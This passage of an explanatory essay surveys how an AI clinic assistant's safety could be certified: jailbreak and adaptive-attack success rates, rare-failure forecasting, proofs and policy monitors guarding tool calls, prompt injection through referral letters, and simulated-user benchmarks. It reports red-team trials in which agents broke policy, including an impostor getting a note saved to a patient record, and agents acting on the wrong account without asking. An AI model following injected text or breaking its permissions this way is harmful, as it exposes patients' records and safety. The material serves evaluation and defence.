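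The table shows results for cybercrime. Each entry is the median interval over the different goals, with 50 conversations per goal.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Path of related questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% |

Jailbreaks were the most effective method against DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who used only jailbreaks would have judged Claude Sonnet 4 far safer than it was against adaptive questions. The models are old, and newer ones may respond differently, but testing on a single distribution of prompts can still mislead. The intervals are also wide: with no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit of Wang and colleagues' two-sided interval is 7.1%.

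In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to bound the worst case instead of an average. Their adversary reads each reply before choosing the next message. If each turn stays safe with probability at least *p*, whatever happened before it, then all *k* turns stay safe with probability at least *p*ᵏ. At 95% per turn, this guarantees only about 60% over ten turns and about 36% over twenty. Guaranteeing 99% over ten turns would require about 99.9% per turn.

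They propose βᵏ as a better guarantee, where β is the worst-case probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps a set fraction of its distance from unsafe territory. Under their definitions, β cannot be greater than *p*, because any turn that meets both conditions is also safe. The improvement they describe requires β to be greater than *p*, so it can appear only if the two numbers are estimated differently. They also prove that *p*ᵏ is exact for some systems, such as one whose turns are independent, so no better formula can hold for every system.

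In experiments on six models, conversations stayed safe more often than the guaranteed minimum, even when the attacker gradually escalated the requests. However, the formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, such as changing five characters, so it doesn't apply when an attacker writes a new sentence.

### When use differs from the test

Every certificate so far assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the system receives in use. For the clinic, this is probably the weakest assumption. Test prompts written by programs or clinicians tend to be complete, but Bean and colleagues found that real people often left out information the model needed.

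A change in the mixture of messages can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the assistant misses 0.5% of clearly described emergencies and 10% of vague ones. If 10% of the test messages are vague, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. If half of the real messages are vague, the rate rises to 5.25%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The clinic can correct for this if it has measured each group separately and knows the real mixture. It can estimate the mixture by having a nurse classify a random sample of incoming messages each month. But the correction doesn't help with kinds of messages that were missing from the test, such as messages about a new illness or in an untested language.

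*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a limit on the error rate still held when the questions changed. The models stated how confident they were, and the system accepted an answer only if the confidence was above a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds on one question set, ARC, to keep the error rate at or below 20%, then applied them to another, TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded the limit by 1.3 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by 29.6, so about half of its accepted answers were wrong. The largest excess was 30.6 points, for a small Gemma model. The thresholds were chosen in the same way for every model, and nothing in the method indicated in advance which models would exceed the limit.

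Attackers are a harder case because they look for failures deliberately. Suppose a random prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of making the assistant disclose a record. Someone who finds one of those prompts can send it every day and share it with others. A low average failure rate gives no protection against this person, because what matters is the worst prompt they can find. Wang and colleagues' adaptive questions represent one attacker with a fixed strategy, so a different strategy requires a new certificate.

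### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test does not record how likely each prompt is to fail. Two prompts may both pass, even though one fails once in a hundred runs and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

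*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* examines how the failure probability of the worst query grows with the number of queries. It first measures the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can often be calculated from the model's token probabilities without waiting for a failure. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that a fraction 1/*n* of queries reach or exceed, which is roughly the highest one would expect among *n* queries. The paper found that each tenfold increase in *n* often multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

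In an invented example, *Q* is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, so the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 queries, which means the worst query would fail about 0.2% of the time. For 100,000 queries, the forecast exponent is 1.78 and the failure rate is about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one run each would very probably have found no failures.

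Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries about dangerous substances from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

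They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The probability of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each query independently has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, 500,000 queries have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure.

These forecasts are useful warnings, but they have no guaranteed confidence level. They depend on the pattern continuing beyond the data and on the queries in use resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the distribution or attackers who adapt. They mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than covering every harmful wording. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the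 time whether any query's failure probability would exceed 50%.

Other methods make rare failures more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for one query at a time, using a modified version of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. If the modified version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, can measure a small probability with far fewer samples, provided the modified model produces the same kinds of failure as the original.

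Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, eight steps with a probability of one in ten each give 10⁻⁸. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied the method to the numbers inside very small transformers, with one to four layers, to estimate how often a given token would be the model's first choice. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Earlier methods that searched through possible inputs often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero, which is dangerous in a safety test. Another earlier method tended to overestimate. Multilevel splitting was often more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but the method that overestimated could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily.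 Nobody has yet shown that these estimates are reliable for a model of the size a clinic would use.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met the same problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. A typical target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

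Butler and Finelli also rejected the obvious shortcut of combining several separately written programs. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent, but showing independence at such low rates takes about as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly. The clinic would face this difficulty if it had a second language model check the first, because both might miss the grey, sweating father for the same reason.

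Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose the clinic initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

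After 3,000 runs without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also have no failures is about 50%. A long record without failures supports confidence about a similar number of future runs, but not about a thousand times as many.

Stronger prior knowledge can change this. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine failure-free operation with evidence that a program may have no faults. Suppose a review of the clinic's query code gives 90% confidence that it can never return another patient's record. There is then a 10% chance that it can, at an unknown rate. If that rate were high, the 3,000 runs would almost certainly not all have been clean, and if it were very low, the next run would be unlikely to fail. The worst case is a rate in between, about one failure in 3,000 runs. Even then, the overall chance that the next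 run fails is about 1.3 in 100,000, compared with 33 in 100,000 under the uniform prior.

The improvement depends on the clinic's 90% confidence in the code. At 50% confidence, the chance rises to about 9 in 100,000. The clinic therefore needs good evidence for its prior belief. For R1, it can get some by examining the code. It has no similar evidence for R2, because there is little reason to believe that a language model will never miss an emergency.

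## Proofs and checks on the software around the model

Examining the clinic's code can go as far as a proof. The language model itself stays unproved, and the proof shows instead that the code around it carries out only permitted actions, whatever the model writes. The statement to prove is

for every text *y* and every state *s*, if the code carries out the action requested in *y*, the policy permits that action in *s*.

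Here *y* is anything the model might write, and *s* describes the clinic's systems at that moment, including who has logged in. The prompt doesn't appear in the statement, so a proof covers every prompt. It also remains valid when the supplier replaces the model.

### Why this works for R1 but not for R2

The clinic's filter limits every database query to the records of the patient who has logged in, so a query for someone else's record returns nothing, even if someone has tricked the model into sending it. To prove R1, a programmer has to show that the service always applies the filter, that the model's output can't change the login, and that the model has no other route to the records. The proof doesn't cover records that the model memorised in training, or letters that a receptionist files under the wrong patient's number.

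A check on actions cannot enforce R2 because it can only stop an action. When the assistant offers the man with the grey, sweating father an appointment instead of an ambulance, the booking breaks no rule. To block it, the code would have to detect that his message describes an emergency, which is what R2 requires of the model. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, met the same limit with agents that handle medical records. Their rules could deny a tool call but could not control what an agent told people in conversation.

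### Restricting the form of an answer

A developer can force a model's output to follow a grammar or a schema, which is a list of required fields and the values each may take. Before the model samples each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. A booking request produced this way always has a correctly formatted date field and a closing bracket. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a missing bracket as an example of a small error that can break an automated process. Showing the model examples of correct output makes this error rarer, but only constraining which tokens it can sample rules the error out.

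The guarantee covers only structure. Scotti and colleagues distinguish structure from factuality, which is correctness about the world, and faithfulness, which is correctness with respect to the prompt. If the clinic's schema requires the field "emergency" to contain "yes" or "no", the model must enter one of them for every message, but "no" is still a valid entry when the message describes a heart attack.

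The constraint can also change the answer. Suppose, without a schema, the model would write "I can't tell from this" with probability 0.90, "no" with 0.06 and "yes" with 0.04. The schema removes the first option, and rescaling the other two gives "no" a probability of 0.60. If the model outputs "no", the program reading the field receives no sign of the doubt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case, in which the answer format changed the advice, suggests this risk is real. A clinic that adds a schema should therefore repeat its tests of R2.

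### Permission for each action

Permission rules determine whether a tool call may go ahead. Mondl and colleagues wrote theirs in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what to which data. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each call against the rules and blocks it if anything goes wrong during the check. The engine never treats the prompt as instructions, so an attacker cannot use the prompt to make it ignore a rule. As long as every call passes through the engine, it is guaranteed to block any call the rules deny.

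Enforcing a policy does not ensure that the assistant remains useful. Mondl and colleagues started from an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents by Hong and colleagues, who had hand-coded checks for only 23 of the rules. Mondl's team used a language model to translate the policy into Cedar, a policy language, and replayed recorded agent runs through the translated policy. Among the ordinary runs that had already passed Hong and colleagues' checks, 86 included an attempt to write to a record, and the Cedar policy blocked 85 of them. Among the runs with manipulative prompts, it blocked all 32.

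Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. They didn't measure usefulness, though, and a rule set that blocks 99% of ordinary writes is little help in telling attacks from normal use. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. In a recorded run, the agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so a live agent might do better.

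### Rules about the order of actions

Cedar keeps no history of its own, which makes it awkward for a rule such as "move an appointment only after the patient has agreed to the new time". Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a run-time monitor for rules of this kind in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The monitor intercepts every tool call and allows it only if

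(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable prohibition holds) and (no check ended in an error).

The rules can refer to the past through three operators. ONCE means that an event has happened at some earlier point, PREVIOUS that something was true at the last relevant event, and SINCE that a condition has held continuously from some event until now. A rule for the clinic might require that the patient has confirmed this exact appointment and that the proposal hasn't changed since. The confirmation has to come from a trusted screen, so a claim in a letter that the patient has agreed doesn't satisfy the rule.

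Sankar and colleagues proved that the monitor allows a call exactly when the call and the history satisfy the logical meaning of the rules. Lean checks this proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a new proof. The guarantee holds only if the facts that the monitor reads match the real database and every call with consequences passes through the monitor.

The monitor was tested on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. The policies contained 45 rules in total, written in 583 lines of Lean.

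| Customer service tasks, all five models | No monitor | Monitor, refusal without reasons | Monitor, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that went through | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which a judge model found a breach of policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The monitor reduced task completion by about four percentage points, or about two when it reported which rule had failed. The two-point drop is not statistically significant. Reporting the failed rule helped four of the five models, but the largest completed fewer tasks with that information (71.2%) than without it (75.9%). Each task ran only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

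The last row of the table is consistent with the zeros in the first because Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each company's policy that a check on tools can enforce, whereas the judge read the whole policy. The judge was also one of the models under test and graded its own conversations, so its figures are approximate.

A stricter set-up reduced the agents' usefulness far more. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but didn't let them write anything. Prompt injection by the user succeeded much less often, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The share didn't fall for the telephone company's tasks, which needed no writing. How much a monitor reduces usefulness therefore depends mostly on how well the permissions match the work. For example, a clinic's assistant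 can't book appointments if it isn't allowed to write to the calendar.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A model receives a clinic's instructions and a stranger's letter as one text, and nothing in its calculation reliably separates them. Information-flow control separates them in the surrounding code, which labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it. Anything computed from several pieces inherits all their restrictions. Since a model's output may depend on everything in its prompt, the output inherits the restrictions of the whole prompt.

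Suppose a referral letter is labelled "untrusted". Once the letter is in the prompt, every action the model proposes is also untrusted, so the code can refuse to send messages or look up records. This is safe, but a single letter can block these actions for the rest of the conversation. *SPA* (2026) uses a plan-first form of the method for agents that keep data from one request to the next. In a plan-first design, the system fixes the sequence of actions from the patient's request before any model reads the letter. The letter can then supply a value, such as the name of a specialist, but cannot add a step.

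The letter can still supply a false value. If it describes a suspected stroke as "routine", the assistant may book a routine appointment even though nobody has tampered with its sequence of actions.

The useful label for R1 specifies who may see a record. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues for enforcing such rules in the data systems rather than in each agent, so that an administrator can write a rule once and developers can change their agents freely. It describes an early rule language, FlowGuard, that enforces rules this way with little loss of speed.

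### A model proposes and a checker decides

When a task's answers are hard to find but easy to check, a model can propose answers until a checker accepts one. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense when proving things about software, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. At the clinic, a model might propose a new timetable after a doctor falls ill, and a short program would check that no room or doctor has two appointments at once.

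With a sound checker, every accepted answer meets the checker's rule. Nothing guarantees that an acceptable answer will arrive. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, studied how long such a loop takes when a model must get a program through four stages, from writing the code to a solver's final approval. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take

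1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ.

That is 8 attempts when δ is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.1. More than 90,000 simulated trials agreed with the formula, but they drew random numbers under the same assumptions, so they confirm the arithmetic and not the behaviour of real models. A real model may repeat one mistake indefinitely. If the property is false, no proof of it exists, so δ is zero and the loop never ends. The clinic needs a limit on the number of attempts and a person who takes over when the model reaches it.

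The checker can sometimes find a correction for a call it refuses. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that finds a small change to the call and proves that the rules allow the new version. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the model proposes to spend 70, the search can find 40 as a replacement. It found a correction for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds.

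A judge model is a poor checker for a loop. *Position* (2026) points out that using one makes soundness probabilistic, and that even strong judges accept too many wrong answers to meet a tolerance below 1%. The risk of accepting a wrong answer grows with each attempt. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad replies and the model produces only bad replies, the chance that at least one is accepted in 14 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

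### Translating a policy into logic

All of these checks enforce a formal rule, but the clinic's policy is in English and has to be translated into one. Language models increasingly do this translation. Amazon offers it commercially in its Bedrock service, according to *VERAFI* (2025).

The sentence "A parent may book for a child" has more than one valid translation into logic. One lets a mother book only for a son under 16, and another lets her book for a son of any age. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which deals with medical devices, warns that a model may settle on one reading of an ambiguous requirement without flagging the ambiguity. Its tool, VeriMed, therefore checks whether the translation of each requirement is stable. The clinic could do something similar by having a model translate the sentence several times and using a solver to find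 a case where the translations give different results. A mother booking for her 19-year-old son is such a case, and the clinic's manager can then decide whether to allow it.

The error figures come mostly from mathematics. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that two specialised translators turned 49% to 59% of a set of problems into correct Lean statements, as judged by another language model. Human evaluators disagreed with that judge in both directions, and according to the paper, most published accuracy figures are inflated because language models did the grading. These translators are now old, and access rules are simpler than mathematical problems, so the figures probably overstate the clinic's risk.

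Automatic feedback helps models fix translations that don't compile, but not translations that misstate the meaning. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) found that when models could revise their work repeatedly using Lean's error messages, more of their translations compiled, but no more of them were correct. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that a tool can even increase the number of translations that compile but misstate the meaning. Mondl and colleagues' system has the same weakness, because a conventional program checked the rules for errors of form and contradictions, but a judge model checked whether they meant the same as the original policy. Sankar and colleagues had people correct the model's drafts by hand.

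*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) measures this danger with the accepted-error rate, the share of wrong translations among those that a check accepts. If a check accepts 80 of the clinic's rules and 4 of them are wrong, the rate is 5%. Even at this low rate, one of the four could be the rule about other patients' records, and the policy engine would then enforce the mistake on every call.

People also find formal rules hard to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access policies fluently but cannot work out precisely what a policy permits. Their tool calculates the exact set of permitted requests and has a model simplify the description of that set. It then measures how much the set covered by the simplified description differs from the exact one, and uses the exact description if they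 differ too much. In a test where people reviewed changes to a policy, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%. For a clinic, a list of what the rules allow is probably a better safeguard than a second model's opinion of the translation.

### The argument for a simple checked layer

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, or guards, that check its behaviour while it runs. Engineers cannot establish very low failure rates by testing alone, so confidence in a critical system has to rest on understanding its design, and nobody understands a large neural network in the necessary detail. The innermost guard may itself use AI, but the last should be conventional software that engineers can examine completely.

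Evidence that software has no faults also makes failure-free tests stronger evidence of reliability, as Strigini and Povyakalo showed. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with 95% confidence that the guard has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* hours without failure likely.

The argument is strongest where the guard needs no AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a drone that must stay within a given block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone and take over at the boundary, however badly the AI flies it. The clinic's filter on database queries is a guard of this type. A self-driving car is harder to guard, because preventing collisions requires locating pedestrians, which takes AI. R2 poses a similar problem, because any guard that detects an emergency has to interpret the message.

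Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers can sometimes change the task until a simple guard is enough, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. The clinic could play a recording with the emergency number before the assistant answers, or route every call that mentions a symptom to a nurse. The recording would play reliably on every call, but it can't detect an emergency, and a man who thinks his father is only tired will wait for it to finish instead of calling the number. Routing works better the more calls go to the nurse, but the system still has to detect the symptom.

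Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise several good objections to relying on guards. A guard adds complexity and can fail or create hazards of its own. It also needs a requirement precise enough for violations to be recognisable. Complex systems can also fail when each part does its job but the parts interact badly. For example, the clinic's filter might correctly hide a boy's record from his mother because nobody has entered her authorisation. If the model then receives an empty result and tells her that he has no known allergies, the boy is in danger even though R1 has held.

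Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with one that tries to make the AI component itself trustworthy through training and testing, and accept that many systems need both. The clinic seems to need both, since confidence in R1 can come almost entirely from the guard, while confidence in R2 has to come largely from measuring the assistant's behaviour.

### Cheaper proofs of ordinary code

Until recently, few organisations could afford to prove anything about their software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks, whereas such work used to take experts years.

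The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small, sound core of a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected them. The results cover 239 test programs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

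A reader who trusts the checker needs to examine only the statements and the model of the machine, not the 180 million lines. The model covers only single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, and it leaves out hardware faults and any libraries that a program loads while running. The restriction to RISC-V is the easiest of these limits to remove. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, published a machine-checked proof about a complete program for the far more common x86 processors.

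For the clinic, easier proof makes it realistic to verify the whole records service against R1, where a small software supplier would once have settled for a review and some tests. But a proof that the service never crashes would not be enough, because a query can return the wrong patient's record without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that errors of this type, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of its purpose, rarely produce the signals that automated tools detect. Someone has to write the rule down before the service can be verified against it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifying the right property and modelling the system accurately. R2 still has no formal property to prove.

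A correct proof of the right property covers only what it models. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. A post of the same title on jmason.ie (2026) quotes the finding that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, but that two bugs turned up outside the part the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software on which the verified program ran.

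## Simulated users, tools and environments

A man phones the clinic and asks, "Can my dad see someone this week? He's not himself." He doesn't describe an emergency, so the assistant's first reply shows little about R2. The tester needs to see whether the assistant asks what is wrong and what it does with the answer. The tester can't write this conversation in advance, because the man's next sentence depends on the assistant's question, and the free appointments depend on what the assistant has already booked. A simulation solves this by using an artificial caller, tools and records that respond to whatever the assistant does.

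### One simulated call

The simulated user is usually another language model with its own prompt. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), the prompt for simulated airline customers contains an opening message and a list of facts that the model may use only when the support agent asks for them. If the agent asks for anything else, the customer must say it doesn't know. The customer must also correct any detail that contradicts its facts, and it ends the conversation once the agent has handled the request or clearly refused it.

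The clinic could set up its call the same way. The opening is the man's question. The facts are that his father, Peter, turned grey and sweaty an hour ago and isn't making sense. The stand-in database holds a few hundred invented patients, an entry that lets the man book for Peter, and a free appointment on Tuesday at 9.20. The look-up and booking tools work as they do in the real system but read and write only this database.

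In one run, the assistant asks for Peter's date of birth, finds his record and asks if there is anything the doctor should know. The simulated caller describes Peter's symptoms. The assistant adds them to the booking, confirms Tuesday at 9.20 and advises calling an ambulance if Peter gets worse. The caller thanks it and the call ends.

A program can then check the database and the log. The booking is accurate and the assistant opened only Peter's record, so the call meets R1. It fails R2 because Peter needed an ambulance at once. The database does not record that failure, so a nurse or a judge model has to read the conversation.

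Good records make it possible to re-examine such a verdict. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) saves a snapshot of the final state and an ordered log of every tool call with its arguments before scoring starts, so a fault in the scoring program can't destroy the evidence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a prompt injection benchmark, found that the benchmark had stored only overall percentages, so nobody could check its verdict on any particular run.

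### Simulation benchmarks

The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. An agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Each task has a written instruction for the customer, a database and a policy that the agent must follow. The agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telephone company whose customers have tools of their own, so the agent sometimes has to talk a customer through a repair.

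The strongest models can now complete nearly all of the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first of 30 models, with a score of 99.3% against an average of 78.6%. The newer τ³-bench is harder, and the best of the four models in LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* scored 72.9%.

A high score in one type of business is weak evidence that a model will score well in another. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* gives four results for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha: 94.7% on the telecom tasks, 76.7% on the airline tasks, 69.9% on the retail tasks and 38.1% on the banking tasks of τ³-bench.

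Published tasks can also leak into the systems under test. In December 2025 the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results for one agent design because the design's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Testing a phone assistant with written conversations misses errors that arise from speech. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which the company ServiceNow ran 213 voice workflows in nine languages. Every system did worse outside English, with task accuracy down by 17 points on average. Some look-ups failed because characters sounded alike, such as the letter Q and the number 9 in Japanese. A clinic's patient numbers could easily cause the same problem.

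### Whether simulated callers behave like real ones

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then compared their conversations with those of 31 models in the same role. For each habit, such as politeness or expressing doubt, they calculated

score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* measures how often the model showed the habit and *H* how often people did. If people expressed doubt in 20% of their messages and a model did so in 5%, the score would be 40. The researchers averaged these scores with measures of how well the simulated customers matched people's success rates and their ratings of the agent.

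On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Its weakest area was communication style, where it scored 45 and people scored 87. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They supplied complete information early, rarely sounded unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

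Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated them on the hardest, so the clinic can't correct a simulated pass rate by subtracting a fixed amount. Success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, whose calls the clinic may have the most reason to test.

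A simulated user can also break its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores this separately from realism and gives the example of a customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent's score may not change, but the agent never had to collect the information, which was part of the task. In the call about Peter, a simulated son who opened with "he's grey, sweaty and confused" would remove the difficulty the clinic wanted to test.

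The clinic can reduce these problems by using several models as callers and having staff play the caller in some of the calls. Staff would still be acting, as were the 451 participants, who worked from written instructions and were not seeking help for a sick relative of their own.

### Whether the stand-in data is realistic

Missing data can make a dangerous agent look safe. garak, a program that probes language models for weaknesses, includes an automated attacker called AgentBreaker. AgentBreaker uses a model to study each of an agent's tools, devise an attack on that tool and check through further conversation whether the attack worked. In December 2026 the software company Red Hat published a trial of AgentBreaker on agents for customer support, travel booking and medical records.

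According to AI in Testing Daily, 84.6% of the agents' tool calls were invalid when the attacker could send 10 requests, compared with 55.8% when it could send 50. A missing patient or customer number caused 98.1% of these failures. When a call in the longer runs returned valid data, the agent broke its policy 79% of the time. In one case, someone posing as a Dr Morgan saved a note to a patient's record without a clinician's approval. If the 79% refers to single calls, a tester who counted every invalid call as safe would have reported a violation rate of about 35% for the longer runs.

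The invalid calls are somewhat realistic, because a stranger who attacks the clinic's assistant may not know any patient numbers either. A former employee or an estranged relative might know one, so the clinic should simulate both kinds of attacker and give the second kind a valid number to start from.

The trial also shows why the database is worth checking. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, disagreed with the database evidence in 668 of 1,237 evaluations (54%), slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

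Poor stand-in data can also distort results in the other direction. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audited a benchmark whose tasks referred to files that did not exist in the shared environment. The scoring program counted the resulting "file not found" errors as cases where the defence had wrongly blocked a legitimate task. The fault showed up because the system had a high rate of wrongful blocking even with no defence in place. Running every test once without the defence would expose this fault.

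*AutoRedClaw* (2026) checks that a test's failure condition isn't already true at the start. Otherwise, an attack meant to delete a file that never existed would count as successful even if the agent ignored it, because the file would be absent afterwards.

Test data can also be too tidy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents ambiguous requests, such as to cancel a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. They varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent acted without asking which reservation the user meant. The newer models they tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

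| Reservations that exist | What the search returned | 36 older agents went ahead | Three newer models went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One, plus a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

When the newer models were given a count of two reservations, they always opened the second one and then stopped. When nothing indicated a second reservation, they were at least as likely to act as the older agents. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this. If nothing an agent is allowed to read differs between the case with one record and the case with two, it must act equally often in both before it asks its first question.

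They then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to τ-bench. When the search returned the added customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the look-up also required the customer's street, the completion rate stayed close to what it was with only one such customer.

This matters for R1 because the clinic's query filter gives no protection if the system identifies the wrong John Murphy. A stand-in database in which every name is unique would never reveal this problem, so the clinic should add patients who share a name, and some who also share a date of birth.

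Even a careful tester may not notice what an environment leaves out. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea agreed on the scoring criteria for a set of data-leak tests, then built two environments independently to see whether the environment affected the findings (Singapore AISI, 2026).

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

The clinic could avoid inventing callers by reusing what real ones wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They worked as follows:

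1. Draw a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
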